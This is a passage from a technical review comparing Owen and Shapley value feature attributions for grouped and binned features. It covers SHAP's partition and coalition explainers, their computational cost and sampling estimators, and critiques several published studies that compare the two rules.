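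SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* describes a newer tool, CoalitionExplainer, that accepts nested groups with any number of members at each level. With one group per feature, it computes the flat Owen values. With no groups, it reproduces the exact Shapley values, and with a binary tree it reproduces PartitionExplainer's output, as the demo shows on housing data. The demo calls the nested results Winter values, a name *Winter Values Thesis* also uses for the extension of Owen values to nested partitions.

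A feature's contributions with all the others masked and with all the others unmasked do not always bound its Shapley value. Column B in the earlier missed-payment example adds nothing in either case, but its Shapley value is 2. The demo, however, suggests that a binary tree gives results close to Shapley values because it evaluates each feature in these two cases, which "bound" its attribution.

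Owen and Shapley values agree for linear models. SHAP's documentation also describes correlations as "accounted for" if the tree groups correlated features, but only in the sense that the group's total attribution does not depend on how the model behaves when the explainer separates those features.

### Which tree the software uses

If the analyst supplies no tree, PartitionExplainer uses the one stored in the masker, the object that fills in absent features. SHAP's `partition_tree` function builds such a tree, using correlation distance by default. This distance is normally 1 minus the correlation, so columns with a strong negative correlation are far apart.

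That default setting is a poor one for indicator columns. Two indicator columns of the same feature are always negatively correlated, because they cannot both be 1. In the running example, b and c have a correlation of −0.5 and a distance of 1.5, while the default column has a distance of 1 from each of them. The clustering therefore joins the default column with an age column before it joins the two age columns. Whichever age column is joined first, the default column receives 3.5 and the age columns receive 6.5 in total. Both results are further from the correct 4 and 6 than the ungrouped Shapley values of 3.67 and 6.33.

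An analyst should therefore build the tree from the list of original features. The documentation describes a `partition_tree` argument for supplying a tree, but the printed signature of PartitionExplainer does not include it. The demo passes the tree to the masker instead.

A limit on model evaluations can change the result too. PartitionExplainer starts with the whole prediction and splits one branch at a time. If it runs out of evaluations, some branches remain unsplit. Rashid and colleagues' version of the algorithm divides each unsplit branch's credit equally among its columns. In tree 1, stopping after the first split would give b and c 3 each instead of 4.5 and 1.5. The feature's total would still be correct, but equal division could also give credit to a column that the model ignores.

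SHAP's notebook *Partition explainer* recommends the permutation explainer for tables because it can follow the same tree as the partition explainer without leaving credit on the branches. The exact explainer can do this too, and with unlimited evaluations all three explainers give the same answer. An "exact" explainer may therefore return exact nested Owen values instead of Shapley values if its masker contains a tree.

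### What an exact calculation costs

Patel's version of the Adult data has 12 features in 106 columns, 15 of them for occupation. The number of coalitions depends on the quantity the analyst wants:

| Quantity | Size of the calculation |
|---|---|
| Shapley values of the columns | 2¹⁰⁶, or about 8 × 10³¹ coalitions |
| Owen value of one occupation column | 2¹¹ × 2¹⁴, or about 34 million marginal contributions |
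| PartitionExplainer with a balanced tree | About 11,000 coalitions at most |
| Group Shapley values of the features | 2¹², or 4,096 coalitions |

For the occupation column, there are 2¹¹ sets of other features that can come first and 2¹⁴ sets of other occupation columns. Each marginal contribution compares two coalitions, and each coalition requires one model run per background row. With 40 background rows, the group Shapley values take 163,840 runs.

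PartitionExplainer is cheap because a balanced tree is shallow. Each split needs two new evaluations and creates four smaller problems, two for each half. With d levels, the total is

a(d) = 4a(d − 1) + 2 = ⅔(4ᵈ − 1)

where a(0) = 0. (Rashid and colleagues print an exponent of d − 1 in the final formula, which does not fit their recurrence.) A balanced tree with n columns has about log₂ n levels, so the cost grows with n². If the tree instead separates one column at a time, n columns require 2ⁿ − 2 evaluations. The quadratic cost that SHAP advertises therefore applies only to balanced trees, and a clustering algorithm may not produce one.

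For an ensemble of decision trees, TreeSHAP is much faster than listing coalitions. The running time of the path-dependent version grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree and the square of the depth. The running time of the interventional version depends on the number of background rows instead of the squared depth. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* cites documentation that recommends 100 to 1,000 rows. The Partition-TreeSHAP algorithm described earlier uses the same kind of shortcut with whole features as players.

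### Sampling groups and members

Even group Shapley values can be too expensive to compute exactly. Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling*, give the example of 200 features in 30 groups, which still leaves about a billion coalitions. They estimate Owen values by sampling. For column b, one draw works as follows:

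1. Pick a random background row.
2. Put the groups in random order and note which ones come before b's group.
3. Put the columns in b's group in random order and note which ones come before b.
4. Copy the applicant's values for all the noted columns into the background row.
5. Run the model with the background value of b, then with the applicant's value, and record the change.

The average change over many draws estimates the Owen value. To estimate a group Shapley value, the analyst skips step 3 and changes the whole group in step 5. With one background row per draw, each draw takes only two model runs. If each draw instead averaged over K background rows, K draws would take about K² runs.

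The sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws. In tree 1, each draw for b gives a change of either 12 or 0, and the average is the Owen value, 4.5. The standard error is about 0.58 after 100 draws and 0.06 after 10,000, so 100 draws are too few to reliably distinguish b's Owen value from its Shapley value of 4.67.

Drawing more samples does not make up for a small background dataset. If the analyst keeps sampling from the same 100 rows, the estimate approaches the Owen value for those rows, which may differ from the value for the whole population. That difference shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of background rows.

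When the algorithm samples each column separately, the estimates may not add up exactly to the prediction minus the average prediction. An analyst can avoid this by drawing one complete order of groups and columns and recording every column's contribution along it. The contributions in each draw then sum to the applicant's score minus the score of the background row.

### Exact values for symmetric trees

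Some models allow an exact calculation without a separate background dataset. The CatBoost library builds symmetric trees, in which every split at a given level uses the same column and threshold. A tree of depth six has 64 leaves, one for each combination of answers to its six splits.

An algorithm can compute a worth in the marginal game using only the value of each leaf and its share of the training rows. For each leaf, it replaces the answers for known columns with the applicant's answers and looks up the value of the resulting leaf. It then averages these values, weighting each by the original leaf's share of the training rows.

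A symmetric version of tree 1 has eight leaves, six of which hold one sixth of the rows each. Setting b to 1 sends two sixths of the rows to the leaf with a score of 12, so the worth of b alone is still 4. The other two leaves, where b = c = 1, are empty. A symmetric tree that splits on both columns always has such leaves, so the problem with impossible inputs described earlier can arise.

*On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* turns this method into a formula for Shapley values. For a tree that uses a different column at each of its m levels, the formula for one column's Shapley value has 2 × 3ᵐ⁻¹ terms, or 486 at depth six. All applicants in the same leaf have the same Shapley values for that tree, so the algorithm can calculate them once and store them in a table. Explaining a new applicant then requires only one lookup per tree. The leaf shares come from the full training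 set, which usually makes them more accurate than estimates from a few hundred background rows.

The paper extends the formula to Owen values. This extension covers features stored in indicator columns, but not CatBoost's own, more complex encodings of categories. Trees from other libraries can be rewritten in symmetric form, but this adds leaves whose shares the original model may not record.

### Checking an output

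An analyst who receives a set of attributions can check them in four steps:

1. Count the attributions. For Patel's model, 12 values mean that the features were the players, while 106 mean that the tool reported columns.
2. Print the groups or tree that the tool used. If it is a binary tree, check whether each feature's columns form a complete branch and how the tree nests the features.
3. Identify the game, the background rows and the scale of the output. Check whether the tool replaced real rows with averages, and whether it explains a probability or log-odds.
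4. Add the attributions to the base value and compare the result with the model's output for the same applicant on the same scale. A gap may come from a different scale, the wrong input row or sampling error.

The attributions in every row of the first table sum to 10, so a tool can pass the last check even if it used the wrong players or game. A stronger test is to compute the group Shapley values directly for a few applicants, with the original features as players, and compare them with the tool's totals. With 12 features, this requires evaluating 4,096 coalitions per applicant.

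## Evidence comparing Owen and Shapley explanations

Owen and Shapley values for the same prediction can differ even when both are correct. An analyst needs a standard for judging attributions to say which explanation is better, and the published comparisons use different standards.

### What "better" can mean

One standard is whether the attributions for a feature's columns add up to the original feature's attribution. The analyst gets the latter by explaining the preprocessing and the model together, as Hwang and colleagues do. In the marginal game, the recovery theorem guarantees that grouped Owen values match, so an experiment can show only how far the summed Shapley values differ from the original feature's attribution. This standard can't be used to judge how a method splits the total among a feature's columns, because the original feature has no such split.

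Another standard is whether the attributions predict the effect of removing inputs. A deletion test removes the highest-ranked inputs first and records how quickly the output changes. If 30% of applicants in the running example have a prior default, removing default lowers the applicant's expected score from 12 to 3.6, while removing the age band lowers it to 4, so default matters slightly more. The Owen totals also rank default first, while the summed Shapley values, as shown earlier, rank the age band first.

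Owen totals always pass this test when a model has only two original features, because the features' totals differ by the same amount as their separate worths. With more features, the totals can fail it. In the earlier example where the score requires a low income and at least one of two missed payments, removing column A alone changes nothing, because column B still records a missed payment. Yet column A receives 2 under the Shapley value and 3 under the Owen value with the payments grouped. Both rules rank income first and the payment columns equal, so a deletion test that uses only the ranking gives the same result for both.

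A person may also understand a model better, or make a better decision, with one explanation than with another. To test this, researchers need human participants, whom they could ask to predict the model's output for a new applicant or choose which factor the applicant should try to change. Asking participants which chart they prefer is a weaker test, since a clear chart can be wrong.

Hwang and colleagues (2025) count an explanation as faithful if its attributions add up to the original prediction. This common check doesn't help compare Owen and Shapley values, because exact values of both kinds pass it by construction once the analyst includes the base value.

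### A study of debt collection

Carta, Spadea and Seneviratne make the most direct claim in favour of Owen values for binned data in *Explainable Federated Learning for U.S. State-Level Financial Distress Modeling*. They used the 2021 National Financial Capability Study, a US survey with 126 multiple-choice questions and more than 25,000 respondents. Their model predicts whether a debt collection agency contacted a person in the past 12 months. About 18% of respondents answered yes and more than 78.5% answered no. The researchers excluded those who did not know or preferred not to say.

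The model is an eight-layer neural network with 11 categorical inputs, such as income range, employment and living arrangements. The survey data store each answer as a number, starting with 0 for the first choice. Carta and colleagues trained the network by federated learning, in which data holders train a shared model without pooling their data. The 50 states and the District of Columbia acted as the data holders. In each of 200 rounds, 12 of them trained the network on their own data and a server averaged the results. The final network had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.741 for a network trained on the pooled data.

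One survey variable combines gender and age in categories such as "male, 25–34". Carta and colleagues included it twice, once grouped by gender and once by age, and then compared SHAP and Owen values:

| Input | SHAP values | Owen values |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and age, two versions | Largest, but different from each other | Both around 0.5 |
| Annual income | About 0.16 | Clustered around zero |
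| Employment | About 0.105 | Clearly away from zero |
| Stock investments | About 0.02 | Clustered around zero |

They found the gap between the two SHAP values surprising, since both versions contain the same demographic information. They considered the equal Owen values more intuitive and concluded that Owen values can suit binned categorical data better.

### Where equal values can come from

Equality would be evidence for the Owen value only if the two versions should receive equal credit. Suppose they form a group of their own, as players 1 and 2. The difference between their Owen values is then

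Ow₁ − Ow₂ = average of [ v(Q ∪ {1}) − v(Q ∪ {2}) ]

where Q contains the groups that join before this one, and the average runs over all orders of the groups. The two values are equal only if each version alone adds the same amount on average. Grouping them does not make this true.

Whether two versions of a variable receive equal values can depend on the choice of game. If each version determines the other, both carry the same information, so they are interchangeable in the conditional game and receive equal Shapley values and equal Owen values. In the marginal game, their values depend on how the network uses each version. Suppose the network ignores the version grouped by age and uses the other to raise a respondent's predicted probability by 0.3, without interactions. In the marginal game, both rules give 0.3 to the version the network uses and 0 to the one it ignores. In the conditional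 game, both rules give each version 0.15 if the remaining inputs are independent of this variable.

Unequal SHAP values may therefore be correct. Carta and colleagues describe the two versions as permutations, which suggests they list the same categories in different orders. If so, a single cut-off could separate men from women in one version and younger from older people in the other. A network could easily rely more on one version than the other.

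Software can also produce equal values if it stops early and divides a group's credit equally. The paper does not report which explainer produced the Owen values. It cites the sampling method of Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues, which would not force the values to be equal, but does not report using it.

The paper also does not report the partition or the value function. If each input was its own group, the Owen value would equal the Shapley value, as Naudot and colleagues note. Any difference between the two columns of results would then come from something else, such as different background data, sampling error or the scale.

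The scale matters because two values of 0.5 would together add 1 to a predicted probability, which is its full range. When the respondents and the background data come from the same population, the attributions must sum to zero on average. If most respondents had such values, the other inputs would therefore have to subtract about 1 on average, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that several of them had values near zero.

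The values may instead be in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. They may also be absolute or rescaled. If each were a share of the pair's total, for example, equal values would always appear as 0.5, even if the pair hardly affected the prediction. Without knowing the scale, a reader cannot compare 0.5 with the SHAP value of 0.16 for income.

Income has one of the largest SHAP values but appears among the inputs with little or no effect in the Owen analysis. Yet the paper's summary lists income among the most influential predictors under both methods. Grouping can change the value assigned to income only through interactions among at least three columns, so such a large drop would require strong interactions or some other difference between the calculations.

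Carta and colleagues also plot Owen values for single answers. The answer "prefer not to say" about living arrangements received zero because nobody in the plotted data had chosen it. They attribute this to the way Owen values compare data, but Shapley values behave the same way. *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains that replacing a categorical value with an identical baseline value has no effect.

The paper also describes Owen values as more stable across states, but its charts for Washington, Hawaii and New York show only SHAP values. Even if Owen values were more stable, that would not show they are accurate, because a method that assigned every input a value of 0.5 would be perfectly stable.

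The study includes no ground truth for the attributions, no deletion test and no user study, so its results do not show that Owen values explain the binned variable better. A direct test would treat the two versions as one player, compute their group Shapley value, and compare it with the sum of their individual Shapley values and the sum of their Owen values. All three calculations would use the same network, background data and scale. Carta and colleagues have released their code, which should make this test easier to set up.

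### A housing example with different background data

*Shapley and Owen values for model output explainability* (2024), a tutorial with code from the Spanish bank BBVA's AI Factory, predicts the logarithm of median house values in 20,640 California districts. It replaces latitude and longitude with a measure of how many districts lie close together, which leaves seven numeric features. The model combines the predictions of two decision trees in a linear regression.

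The tutorial computes Shapley values with KernelExplainer and Owen values with PartitionExplainer for 500 test records. For one record, the attribution to median income differs considerably between the two. The tutorial presents this difference as a result of grouping correlated features, such as the average numbers of rooms and bedrooms.

However, the two explainers used different background data. KernelExplainer received 2,520 rows, a number the authors chose with a formula that bounds sampling error. For PartitionExplainer, the code passes all 18,576 training rows to the object that fills in absent features, but leaves that object's settings at their defaults. According to SHAP's documentation, the default is to sample 100 rows from any larger dataset. The average prediction over 100 random rows has about five times the sampling error of the average over 2,520. This may explain part of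 the difference for median income.

The tutorial's code also groups features differently from its text. The text describes one set of groups, with the Owen value dividing each group's total among its members. The code supplies a full binary tree built from correlations, so PartitionExplainer computes values for nested groups, which can differ from the Owen values for a single set of groups.

KernelExplainer and the Owen-value explainer both use the marginal game, so both ignore correlations when they fill in absent features. Changing the groups does not remove the resulting bias, although the tutorial attributes it to KernelExplainer and recommends Owen values partly for that reason.

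A controlled comparison would have taken little compute, because seven features have only 128 coalitions. With the same 100 background rows, 12,800 model runs per record would give exact Shapley values and exact Owen values for any partition. Even then, the example would only show how much the two differ, because it has no ground truth, deletion test or user study. It also has no categorical or binned features.

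### Electricity forecasts with a known answer

Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025) do have a ground truth in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*. Their model, SHAPformer, is a neural network that forecasts a week of hourly electricity load from the previous week's load and other inputs, such as the hour, month and holidays. During training, they hid each day's load and each of the other inputs half of the time. The network therefore learned to forecast from any subset of inputs, so computing a coalition's worth requires no background rows.

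One study uses the Owen value to treat past load the same as the other inputs, although past load consists of seven separate days. The method first assigns credit to past load as one player, then divides that credit among the days.

To test the explanations, Hertel and colleagues generated artificial load data from known formulas. They computed the true attributions by applying Shapley's rule to these formulas, with past load as one input. When they resampled unknown inputs, they preserved known dependencies. For example, they did not resample the hour of day when the day of the week was known for every hour, because the day changes at midnight and so determines the hour.

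SHAPformer's average attributions were close to the true ones, except that it underestimated the month's contribution. Two other methods, both applied to a standard network of the same type trained only on complete inputs, were less accurate. One, SHAP's permutation explainer, treated every hourly value as a separate player. The other grouped the inputs much as SHAPformer does, but filled in absent groups with sampled values.

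These results don't isolate the effect of the Owen value, because SHAPformer also differs from the other two methods in its training and in how it handles absent inputs. The standard network may have learned different patterns, so an explanation could describe those patterns correctly and still differ from the true attributions. Grouping alone was not enough to match the true attributions, and the grouped method gave some importance to two inputs of pure noise that the permutation explainer ignored.

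Hertel and colleagues could have compared the two rules without running the model again. The artificial data have seven past days and seven other inputs, so there are 16,384 coalitions. The Owen formula uses the worths of all of them because past load is the only group with more than one member. Ordinary Shapley values use the same worths with different weights. Comparing both results with the true attributions could then have shown which rule gives the better total for past load, but not which one divides that total better among the days.

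On real load data from a German grid operator, SHAPformer assigned the most importance to past load, while the other methods assigned the most to the hour and the day of the week. The true attributions for these data are unknown. The two networks forecast almost equally well, with typical errors of 266 and 263 megawatts, so they may have reached similar forecasts in different ways.

Grouping made explanations faster. With the same standard network, the grouped method took 3.5 seconds per explanation on the real data, compared with 484 seconds for the permutation explainer. SHAPformer took 0.6 seconds, partly because it needs no sampling.

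### Removal tests on networks and images

Sussek and Heindorf tested how well explanations of their network models identify the inputs that a prediction needs. For each explanation, they kept only the highest-ranked inputs and measured how closely the new prediction matched the original. Across their datasets and measures, the explainer based on Owen values had an average rank of 1.58, where 1 is best. The explainer based on Shapley values averaged 2.19, and two earlier methods averaged 2.92 and 3.31.

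The new Shapley explainer ranks whole events, such as one person's edit of a Wikipedia page, while the new Owen explainer ranks the features of events. The Owen explainer can therefore keep the useful part of an event and discard the rest, which gives it an advantage when few inputs remain. It was also applied only to the three events that the Shapley explainer had ranked highest. Comparing the two rules would require ranking the same features with both.

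The Owen version's advantage varied by dataset. Sussek and Heindorf deleted the remaining events and measured the average difference from the original prediction. On artificial data, where the model predicts a time, the difference was 0.27 for the Owen version and 6.25 for the Shapley version. On the Wikipedia data it was 0.045 and 0.048, and on data about online courses it was 0.067 for both. The Owen version was slower, taking about 50 seconds per event, while the Shapley version took 1.8 seconds for an entire explanation.

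The finer explanations helped to find a programming error. In the artificial data, one event kept receiving a high Shapley value although it carried no useful information. The Owen values assigned most of that credit to a node whose features were all zero. Sussek and Heindorf then found that the software filled in missing neighbours with events at time zero, which revealed the time the model was supposed to predict. However, Shapley values for the same features might have led to the same discovery.

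Tests on images mostly compare ways of grouping pixels. Rashid and colleagues applied Owen's rule to two kinds of groups and found that those following shapes and colours generally did better than rectangular ones in insertion and deletion tests. One of their test models adds up the contributions of individual pixels, so its exact Owen values equal its Shapley values for every grouping. Any difference on that model must come from stopping the calculation before the software has split all the groups. Zhou and colleagues, however, compared their Owen-based method with SHAP, and it did better on four of five image scores and worse on the other.

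### What users have judged

We found no user study or deletion test that compares Owen and Shapley values on binned features.

The user study by Rashid and colleagues comes closest to evaluating grouped explanations. They showed 20 people four images each and asked them to rank four heat maps by how helpful they were for understanding the model's prediction. The map with groups that follow shapes came first in 51% of the rankings, and the map with rectangular groups in 6%. Both maps show Owen values, so this result concerns the choice of groups. GradCAM and LIME, which use neither Owen nor Shapley values, came first in 33% and 10%. The study asked for participants' opinions but did not ask them to use the maps to predict what the model would do.

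Studies of tabular data have addressed other questions. *CoAX* (2026) examines how people interpret LIME and SHAP explanations of data on wine, forests and income, with only five attributes per dataset. It compares signed attributions with a simpler display that shows only the factors supporting the prediction. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) selects features that are informative and easy to understand, trains a random forest on them, and collects feedback on the resulting SHAP-based explanations. It assumes that users can follow an explanation only if they understand the features it names.

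If that is right, replacing 15 bars for occupation columns with a single bar labelled "occupation" could help readers whichever rule is used to calculate its value. To compare the rules themselves, a study would therefore have to show every participant one bar per feature and vary only the values. In the original running example, some participants would see 3.67 for default and 6.33 for age band, and others would see 4 and 6. Most would probably draw the same conclusion from both charts. The study would be more informative if it used cases where the leading factor depends on the rule, as it does when 30% of applicants have a prior default.
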